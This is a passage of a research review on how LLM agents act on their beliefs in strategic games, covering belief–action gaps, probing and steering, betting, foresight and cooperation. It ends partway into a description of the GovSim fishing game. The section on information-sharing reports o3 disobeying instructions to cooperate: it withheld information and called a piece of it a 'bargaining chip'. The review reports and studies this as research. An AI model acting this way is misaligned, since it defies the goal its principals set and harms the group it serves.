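| Belief that the other plays A | A earns | B earns | Gap if the agent plays A | Gap if the agent plays B | Value of knowing the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

A is the better choice when the agent's belief is above two thirds. Near that threshold, a wrong move loses very little payoff, so counting wrong moves can make an agent look much worse than measuring its lost payoff would. Counting is also more sensitive to errors in measuring the belief. If the agent's real belief is 0.6 and a probe measures it as 0.7, the agent's correct choice of B counts as a mistake, but the apparent loss is only 0.1.

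A game can test whether an agent acts on its belief only if the best action depends on that belief. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a selfish player does best by defecting whatever the other player does, so knowing the other player's move would be worth nothing to it. An agent that always defects therefore has a gap of zero whatever it believes, even if it never uses its belief. An agent that cooperates, believing the other player will cooperate with probability q, has a gap of (1 + 4q) − 3q, or 1 + q. It loses between 1 and 2 points under every possible belief, so its mistake must be something other than a failure to act on its belief. Perhaps it misread the payoffs or was trying to achieve something else.

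### Correct predictions, wrong moves

Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with a simplified ring-network game. The opponent chooses X or Y, and Y always gives the opponent a higher payoff. The model chooses U or V, and V gives it a higher payoff if the opponent plays Y. The opponent has a dominant action but the model doesn't, so the model can confidently predict the opponent's move and then has to use that prediction to choose its own.

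Fan and colleagues asked each model for its move in three ways. The first prompt asked for it directly. The second asked the model to predict the opponent's move and then, later in the same conversation, to choose its own. The third told the model what the opponent would play. Each model played 80 games under each prompt, 20 with each of four sets of payoffs. In half of the games, they swapped the payoffs of U and V because models tended to favour one of the names.

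| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for a move only:** correct move | 19% | 28% | 3% |
| **Asked for a prediction first:** correct prediction | 58% | 96% | 99% |
| **Asked for a prediction first:** correct move | 11% | 46% | 69% |
| **Told the opponent's move:** correct move | 35% | 88% | 100% |

GPT-4 could predict the opponent and could respond to a known move, but it failed to combine the two in almost a third of games. When it had to do everything at once, it chose correctly in only two of 80 games. Random choices would have been right in about 40, so GPT-4 wasn't guessing, and something fairly consistent must have led it to the wrong move.

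Results from two of the four sets of payoffs suggest that GPT-4 didn't choose U merely because it was less certain of its own prediction than of a move given in the prompt. In those games, U and V have the same average payoff if the opponent is equally likely to play X or Y, so V is the better choice whenever Y is more than 50% likely. GPT-4 still chose U in 13 of those 40 games after being asked for a prediction.

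Fan and colleagues found that the models went wrong in different ways. GPT-3.5 mostly overlooked its prediction. It chose correctly about 60% of the time when U and V had the same average payoff, but only about 30% when U had the higher average, as if the opponent could still make either move. GPT-4 more often changed its prediction while choosing its move. This is arguably closer to an unstable belief than to a belief–action gap, because the move may have fitted the new prediction.

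Akata and colleagues found a similar failure over repeated rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players choose between football and ballet and earn nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, one earns 10 points and the other 7, and if both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. People often handle this conflict by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a program that alternated between the two options.

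GPT-4 kept choosing football, the option it preferred, while the program alternated between football and ballet. The two matched only half the time, however the researchers worded the prompt. That earns GPT-4 50 points in ten rounds, while following the program's alternation would have earned 85. Further tests showed that GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves. It gave up 7 points in every round where it predicted ballet and chose football.

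GPT-4 coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Asking for a prediction first also led to more successful coordination with human players. The request gave GPT-4 no new information, so the improvement suggests that it hadn't been using its prediction. The improvement would be surprising if GPT-4 had been holding out on purpose, hoping that the other player would give in. A player might do that because, if it worked, GPT-4 would earn 10 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would average by taking turns.

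The same researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma results show why the choice of game matters. They told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and cooperate in every other round, and GPT-4 defected throughout. Constant defection earns the most points against such an opponent, so GPT-4's play was consistent with what it had been told, and its belief–action gap was zero.

Newer models differ widely in the Battle of the Sexes. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated games and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Coordination rates alone aren't enough to determine whether Llama failed to predict its partner or failed to act on its predictions.

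### What better use of a decoded belief would earn

Sobotka and colleagues measured the gap between models' beliefs and actions in the same matrix games they used to study how beliefs form. In 1,000 games with random payoffs, they decoded each model's belief about how often the opponent played A and calculated the best response to that belief. They then compared the expected payoff of that response with that of the model's own mix of A and B.

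For all three open-weight models, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded belief would have given it 96.2% of the remaining improvement. With two actions, random play earns halfway between the worse action and the better one, so Llama's score is equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time, weighting each game by how much is at stake. Acting on the decoded belief would raise this to about 99%.

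The 95% figure makes these results sound worse than they are because it includes even very small losses. If a model gives the better action a probability of 99%, it earns slightly less than if it always took that action, and the game counts towards the 95%. The size of the loss is more informative. Sobotka and colleagues also compared the best response with each model's single most likely move, and the best response still earned more on average.

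A bigger difficulty is that much of this loss has little to do with beliefs. When payoffs are random, one of the agent's two actions is dominant in half of all games, so any belief leads to the same best response. Even in the other half, one action often has a much higher average payoff. If the opponent's mix of moves is also random, a player that ignores the game record and always picks the action with the higher average payoff would cover about 87% of the distance between random and best play. Llama covered 34%. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from failing to choose well between the payoffs in its prompt, which it could have compared without knowing anything about its opponent.

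One reason for the bad choices is that the model prefers certain letters. When the best response was labelled A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first didn't help, because the preference was for the letter, not its position. An agent with this preference can act against its belief when the better action is labelled B.

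The models could also play well when their decoded beliefs were poor. In the hardest opponent-type test, where the decoded belief was sometimes close to chance, Llama chose the best response to the true type in 94% of games and Qwen3 32B in 86%. Both did so more often than in the simplest version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without first working out a type. If so, the models didn't need the belief that the probe was meant to detect.

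The gap is much smaller in at least one newer model. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the best response to its stated belief would have earned more than the action it chose in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. It too favoured one letter, in its case B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly favoured neither letter.

### Changing the belief to see if the move changes

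Across all the games, the correlation between the decoded probability that the opponent would play A and the model's own probability of playing A was below 0.15 for Llama and Qwen. A perfect player would also score near zero, because with random payoffs the best response to A is A in some games and B in others, and these cases cancel out. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models ignored their beliefs.

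Sobotka and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's belief about its opponent's strategy within a game. They left the prompt unchanged but added multiples of a linear probe's weights to the model's activations, so that the probe would predict a different strategy. Moving the activations in the direction of these weights raises the probability the probe assigns to that strategy. The researchers then compared the model's new moves with those it made when the opponent really did have that strategy.

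In the matrix games, this steering moved the models' choices closer to the target in around 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the success rate was close to chance. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, but the direction used there came from the cruder method that had already done badly at decoding the secret word. The matrix-game results suggest that the decoded direction has some influence on the move, but much less than if the move depended mainly on it.

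Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a much larger effect on the models' moves. It also made them more likely to choose B when B was the better action, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs across the three games.

GPT-4 had a perfect record in the ring-network game when the prompt gave it the opponent's move, but that task required less calculation. An agent that knows its opponent will play Y only has to compare two payoffs. If it knows instead that the opponent plays A 63% of the time, it has to multiply four payoffs by their probabilities, add them up in pairs and compare the totals. Without room to write out its working, the model has to do this calculation internally.

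### Whether the model ever used the decoded belief

A probe can decode information that a model does not use, so Llama's moves might follow from a different, worse estimate of its opponent. In that case, Llama would not have acted against its beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that relying on a worse estimate is one way the gap can arise, not an alternative to it. Every later component of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does, so those components can easily extract the accurate estimate. The network then only has to compare the expected payoffs of two actions.

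The estimate of the opponent's type did not disappear before the model chose its move. In Llama, the type suddenly became easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's coming move became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. The type could still be decoded in the final layers. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type and then using it, but it doesn't show that the estimate influenced the move.

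Their best answer to the objection is that the open-weight models also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs, which can be measured without a probe. But stated beliefs have their own weakness, because the models gave them in response to a separate prompt. A model might estimate the opponent's strategy only when asked for it, and not when it just has to name a move. In the ring-network games, GPT-4 chose correctly 3% of the time when asked only for a move and 69% of the time when it had to predict the opponent first, so the question may have led it to form a belief it wouldn't otherwise have had.

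The best evidence that a model acts against its beliefs comes from experiments where the belief and the move appear in the same conversation. Fan and colleagues' games meet that condition, and GPT-4 still made errors in 31% of them, although in some of those cases it changed the belief rather than acting against it.

The right fix for such an agent depends on why it fails. If it forms no belief before it moves, asking it for a prediction may be enough. If it has the right belief but can't work out the best response, it needs help calculating the payoffs, perhaps from a separate program.

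### Betting against a stated probability

Betting is a simple way to test whether a model acts on its stated beliefs. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was. In a separate prompt, they gave each model $100 and the market's probability and asked it to bet.

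Suppose the market puts an event at 45.4% and a model puts it at 70%. A $10 bet on the event pays about $22 if it happens. By the model's own estimate, that bet makes an average profit of $5.42, while a $10 bet against the event loses $4.51 on average. The model should therefore bet on the event when its estimate is above the market's and against it when its estimate is below.

The best amount depends on the goal. One version of the prompt told models to maximise the logarithm of their money, which penalises large losses more heavily. The best bet is then this share of their capital:

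(p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the model's probability and m is the market's, with p above m. If p is 55.4% and m is 45.4%, the model should bet $18.30 of its $100.

Every model bet on the side its stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best amount than a bet of zero. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made perfect bets on a fair coin toss when the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%, so difficulty with betting itself doesn't explain the stronger models' errors.

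Seeing the market's probability could have changed a model's belief, but it usually shouldn't have changed which side the model bet on. A model that starts at 70% and treats the market's 45.4% as evidence might move to 60%, but it should still bet on the event, just with less money. Random variation in the stated probabilities can't fully explain the results either. It would push the rate of correct bets down towards 50%, but the GPT models were below that, so something must have systematically led them to bet against their beliefs.

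The prompt may be partly responsible. Pal and colleagues' sample prompt for the Metaculus bets contains one worked example, a bet on Yes, while the prompt for the coin toss has an example for each side. A model that copied the Metaculus example would tend to bet on Yes regardless of its belief. It would also make similar bets under both goals, and these models' bets under the two goals did have a correlation of around 85% to 90%.

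Pal and colleagues found no strong link between a model's accuracy at forecasting and how closely its bets followed its beliefs. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the goal and how they measured the belief. With only seven models, even 0.64 could easily be due to chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Smolin and Wilder have since found much closer agreement between stated beliefs and decisions in the strongest models.

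In another test, the researchers challenged a model's answers to questions, for example by telling the model that it was incorrect. A model that acts on its beliefs should defend the answers it is confident in more often than those it doubts. A score of 1 means that the chance of defending an answer always rises with confidence, and −1 means that it always falls. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

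These scores can depend heavily on how researchers measure the belief. For one set of factual questions, researchers measured Llama 3.1 8B's confidence by the probability it gave to a single token when asked whether its answer was true. The model scored −0.89, which suggests that it behaved almost perfectly irrationally under challenge, giving up its most confident answers most readily. When the researchers instead asked each question 100 times and counted how often the model gave the same answer, the score was 0.64, which suggests fairly sensible behaviour.

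### How reasoning affects the choice

Okcu and colleagues (October 2026) studied how the gap between a model's beliefs and actions changes while it reasons. In their nine-by-nine grid, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal. The model received the full map at every step, so its "belief" concerned its own position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They analysed 3,194 decisions, comparing the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to answer immediately.

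Calculating the gap also requires a payoff for each move, and the grid has no points. Okcu and colleagues therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each situation. This method finds the values that make the observed moves most likely, assuming that the agent tends to move towards what it values. They took the beliefs from probes.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
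|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the belief–action gap by over 40%, even though the decoded belief became less certain. In situations that the probes hadn't seen in training, the most likely decoded position was exactly right 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. The moves therefore apparently improved for a reason other than a clearer picture of the grid.

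The fall in the gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers inferred one set of values from the moves made before reasoning and another from those made afterwards. The first set predicted only 29% of new moves correctly and the second 45%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Since the method picks values that make the agent's moves look sensible, a better fit tends to shrink the gap by itself. The greater uncertainty may not indicate a problem either, because the probes read the last few tokens of the reasoning, and by then the model may have already chosen a direction and no longer need its exact position.

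To track how decisions formed, Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to name a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning. For some decisions, they also asked it six questions at each point about nearby walls, the key and the door.

These answers had little to do with the changes of mind. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these it answered all six questions correctly both before and after. This is better evidence of a gap between beliefs and actions than the probes provide, because the model gave its answers and its preferred move from the same point in its reasoning. It isn't conclusive, because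 the questions didn't cover everything that matters. For example, the model could know where the walls are and still be wrong about which route is shortest.

Editing the text of the model's reasoning influenced its move far more than editing its activations. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the move less than 10% of the time. Steering the activations towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations of the last twelve tokens with those from another decision worked in about 21%. The researchers point out that other edits might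 work better, so these failures don't prove that the model ignores the information in those activations.

If written reasoning largely determines the move, asking an agent to write down its prediction and work out the payoffs is a sensible way to narrow the gap between belief and action. But closing the gap, whether through prompts or training, helps only if the belief is accurate. In the worked example, the agent believes the other player will choose A with probability 0.9, when the true figure is 0.3. It averages 1.2 points if it acts on that belief and 2.3 if it acts against it. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied had a similarly mistaken belief when it took tit-for-tat for an opponent against which defecting would have been the right response.

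## Foresight, and how to tell its absence from selfish calculation

An agent can predict the other player's next move, choose the best response to it and still do badly, because its own move affects later rounds. Foresight means taking those effects into account, including how others will react. An agent without foresight may defect against a partner who retaliates. But an agent with perfect foresight will also defect if that earns more in the long run, so an experimenter can't tell from a defection alone which kind of agent made it.

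### Four reasons for the same move

Suppose an agent defects against grim trigger in the first round of a game with a continuation probability of 0.99. It could have done so for at least four reasons, and different evidence would identify each one.

| Why the agent defects | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It can't work out the consequences | It predicts the later moves or total payoffs wrongly when asked |
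| It can work them out, but doesn't unless asked | It predicts them correctly when asked, and then cooperates |
| It works them out but gives them little weight | It states the totals correctly and still defects, but cooperates when defecting pays slightly less |
| It rightly finds that defection pays | Defection does earn more in this game, and the agent cooperates in games where it doesn't |

Inability is easiest to recognise when the players have no conflict of interest. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, frontier models failed at simple coordination tasks, partly because they reasoned badly about their partners. Selfishness is unlikely to explain these failures, since both partners gain by coordinating.

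Asking an agent about consequences can change its behaviour, as asking GPT-4 for a prediction did in the ring-network game. To test foresight in a similar way, researchers could ask the agent what total payoff it expects from cooperating and from defecting, then compare its moves with and without the question.

Low weight on the future is harder to show, because an agent that discounts later rounds heavily and one that ignores them completely both defect against grim trigger. A smaller reward for defecting can separate them. Suppose an agent values a point in the next round at w times a point now, and T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It should cooperate with grim trigger when:

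0.99 × w ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)

The right-hand side is 0.5 with the usual T of 5, and 0.33 with a T of 4. An agent whose w is 0.4 would therefore defect in the first game and cooperate in the second, while an agent that ignores the future would defect in both.

### One round and many rounds

A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no later consequences to foresee, so defecting in it isn't a failure of foresight.

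Newer models almost always defect in such games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four one-round social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected in nearly every game. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four. This cooperation isn't evidence of foresight, because there was no later round in which to recover the points it gave up. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant action correctly and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

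Over many rounds, the same defection can lose far more points than it gains. At a continuation probability of 0.99, defecting against grim trigger gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round that takes place. An agent that counts only the present round and the next one still comes out 0.02 points ahead by defecting. If it counts one more round, it comes out 1.94 points behind, so looking two rounds ahead is enough to see that cooperation is better. If it counts every round, it loses the 196 points calculated earlier.

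Defection can be reasonable even at 0.99, for instance when the agent has already set off grim trigger or is testing why its partner cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection also barely lowers the agent's total payoff. Steady defection against a partner who reciprocates is therefore much better evidence of short-sightedness than a single defection.

### Changing the game so that cooperation pays

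If a model defects only because defection earns it more, it should cooperate when the rules change to favour cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with four kinds of rule, which they call mechanisms. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator earns 0.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
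- **Reputation.** Players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's past partners behaved towards others.
- **Mediators.** A player can let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing a move directly, whatever the other player does.
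- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their moves. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes dominant.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support cooperation as an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this result holds if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

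The table shows the models' average payoffs, on a scale where 0 is what they would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
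| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same models that defected almost every time in a single round often cooperated when doing so served their own interest. This suggests that their one-round defection was mostly sound selfish calculation. In their written reasons, they most often cited their own payoffs and equilibrium, which also fits this interpretation.

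Mediators and contracts, the two mechanisms that scored highest, reward cooperation immediately, so they need no foresight about later rounds. Repetition and reputation reward cooperation only later, so weak foresight could explain their lower scores. But these mechanisms also require a player to guess how its partners will behave, and a player that guesses wrong can fail to cooperate even if it looks far ahead.

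First-round moves are more informative, because no partner has yet done anything to provoke retaliation. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of a repeated public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, and of a repeated Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of both games when each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so these early defections may be short-sighted. They could also come from a reasonable suspicion that the other players would defect.

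Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the Prisoner's Dilemma between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which made little difference under repetition. With these payoffs, cooperating with grim trigger or tit-for-tat is best at any probability above 0.5, so an agent with perfect foresight would also behave the same way at all three values, and the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. Comparing 0.3 with 0.7 would be a better test. The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with foresight, because cooperation there tended to be higher when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the incentives imply.

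### Reasoning and free-riding

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason before answering cooperated less than conventional ones. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-round games, testing each model 100 times in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or contribute them to a pool that the researchers doubled and split equally. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

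| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Prompting a model to reason had a similar effect. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first.

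A one-round game can't show a failure of foresight, so these drops must have another cause. Because the prompt didn't give the models a goal, reasoning may have changed what they were trying to achieve. A model might treat sharing as the polite response when it answers directly, but treat the same prompt as a points-maximising problem when it reasons.

The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used a repeated game, where foresight matters. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could also join a group that let its members pay to reward or punish each other.

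Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than people did in an earlier experiment with a similar design, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In 69% of cases it contributed five tokens or fewer, which none of the four conventional models ever did, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Free-riding also left o1-mini with lower earnings, 39.8 tokens a round compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o.

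Whether contributing nothing is short-sighted depends on how the other agents react. If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens before any rewards or punishments. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends it with 47.4, a gain of 15.4. The pool starts afresh each round, unlike a fish stock that agents can exhaust, so free-riding harms the agent later only if it changes what the others do. If the others stop contributing, everyone gets 20 tokens a round, 12 fewer than under full cooperation, and after two such rounds the free-rider has lost more than it gained. If the others keep contributing regardless, free-riding remains the most profitable choice.

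The agents whose cooperation declined often reasoned about only one round. Compared with agents whose cooperation grew, they were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to Nash equilibrium and 28 points more likely to argue for free-riding. o1-mini reasoned that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because the group had no way to enforce cooperation. That is correct for a single round, but it leaves out that the others may respond by contributing less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't give the agents a goal either, so o1-mini may not have been trying to maximise its total over all 15 rounds.

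More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less as the game went on. This is a weak test of foresight, because the researchers told the models in advance only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat.

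The difference between reasoning and conventional models has since narrowed. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in one-round games, with or without reasoning. When the games were repeated, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models, so even models that answer directly may have learned the same habits.

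### Predicting one move or a whole strategy

An agent can fail to cooperate simply because it looks only one move ahead. Predicting its partner's next move before choosing its own helped GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the same step leads an agent to defect whatever it predicts.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that predict whole strategies instead. Each agent assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be following and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy at random from those probabilities and plays the best long-run plan against it. Kang uses random draws because LLMs' choices vary and don't reliably maximise expected payoff.

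An agent that acts on a single draw loses less on average as it becomes more certain. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two separate draws would give different strategies. For an agent that gives two strategies probabilities of 90% and 10%, that chance is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

Kang proves that if every agent plays this way, their play will eventually stay close to some Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The proof makes several assumptions:

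- The game never ends, and every agent sees all the moves.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, which includes the one its opponent is really following.
- The moves eventually reveal that strategy, or narrow the list to strategies that would give the agent the same payoffs whatever it does from then on.
- Agents carry out the plans they choose.
- The game isn't one of a class, including rock-paper-scissors, where play may never settle near an equilibrium.

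It is a strong assumption that the list contains the opponent's real strategy. If the opponent is also learning, its strategy includes how it will react to everything the agent might do, and a short list of simple rules is unlikely to contain such a strategy.

Under similar assumptions, agents that predict only the next move settle into an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The theorem for agents with foresight doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because two agents that always defect are also in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

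Kang tested both kinds of reasoning with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games. These were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes, a game about two firms that run promotions, one about a seller who can secretly sell low-quality goods, and one in which a helper supports a recipient who can work or shirk. While the helper helps, the recipient loses 1 point a round by working and nothing by shirking, so a short-sighted recipient shirks. The helper then stops helping for good, and the recipient loses 2 points a round even if it works. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the recipient loses 4 points in total if it works from the start and 6 if it shirks once.

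Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75 after each round. Kang compared three methods:

- **Direct answer.** The model chose a move with its reasoning switched off.
- **Next move.** The model predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own.
- **Whole strategy.** The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The software then simulated possible plans against that strategy and chose the one with the highest payoff.

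In the main comparison, the prompt described a cooperative pattern of play and told the model to expect its opponent to follow that pattern. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs of each game.

| What counted as success | Direct answer | Next move | Whole strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, with known payoffs | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
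| The described cooperative pattern, with known payoffs | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs learned during play | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The results fit the theory, but they don't show that Qwen can look ahead on its own, because the software simulated the later consequences and the prompt supplied a favourable belief about the opponent. Kang didn't test Qwen with its ordinary reasoning switched on and no other help, so we don't know whether it would have worked out those consequences without the simulation.

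Short-sightedness doesn't explain all the zeros either. In the Battle of the Sexes, matching the partner is the best move in every round. A model that predicted its partner would follow the described pattern should therefore have followed it too, even if it looked only one move ahead. Something else must have gone wrong in that game. For example, the model may not have predicted that its partner would follow the pattern.

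### When helping costs nothing

Another way to separate selfishness from inability is to test agents on tasks where they lose nothing by cooperating. In *The Collaboration Gap*, 32 models solved mazes alone and in pairs, and many that did well alone did much worse together. This comparison doesn't identify which part of working together fails.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task required four pieces of information that were initially spread among the agents. There was no limit on how often an agent could request pieces from others, send copies of its own or submit finished tasks. Sending a copy cost nothing. The prompt instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

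A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting every finished task. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% as many, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software made all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested they were unwilling to share. When the software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested they were unable to do the work. The table gives each model's score as a share of the program's.

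| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting what it needed, while o3 was good at requesting but did not share readily. Because o3 did nearly perfect work when others' help was automatic, Yadav and colleagues conclude that it could do the tasks but withheld information from the other agents.

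The agents' private notes from each round support this for o3. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In a sense, o3 was looking ahead, but to later trades that the group didn't need because everyone could share everything for free.

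The case against o3-mini is much weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the requests, although this should have made the job easier for a willing agent. But it had answered 95% of requests before the change, and only 0.1% of its notes contained similar language. The software sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, and the number of messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23. o3-mini may have struggled to handle so many messages rather than been unwilling to help.

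Some of o3's failures also look like inability. With nothing automated, it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces. Leaving a finished task unsubmitted lowers o3's revenue and the group's, so neither selfishness nor bargaining explains this failure.

Yadav and colleagues then gave agents a bonus for each piece they sent, worth a tenth of a task. o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. If unwillingness to share had been o3's only problem, the bonus should mainly have made it answer more requests. But the percentage of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the percentage of finished tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Instructions that spelled out when to request, send and submit also raised its output by 83% without a bonus. Unwillingness to share was probably part of o3's problem, but it can't explain the whole gap between 17%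 and the optimum.

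## Shared resources that agents exhaust

Overusing a shared stock such as a fishery lowers everyone's later catch even if nobody retaliates, because fish that agents catch this month can't reproduce. The best-known game of this kind for LLM agents is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

### A lake that refills by doubling

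Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the software carries out all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left.
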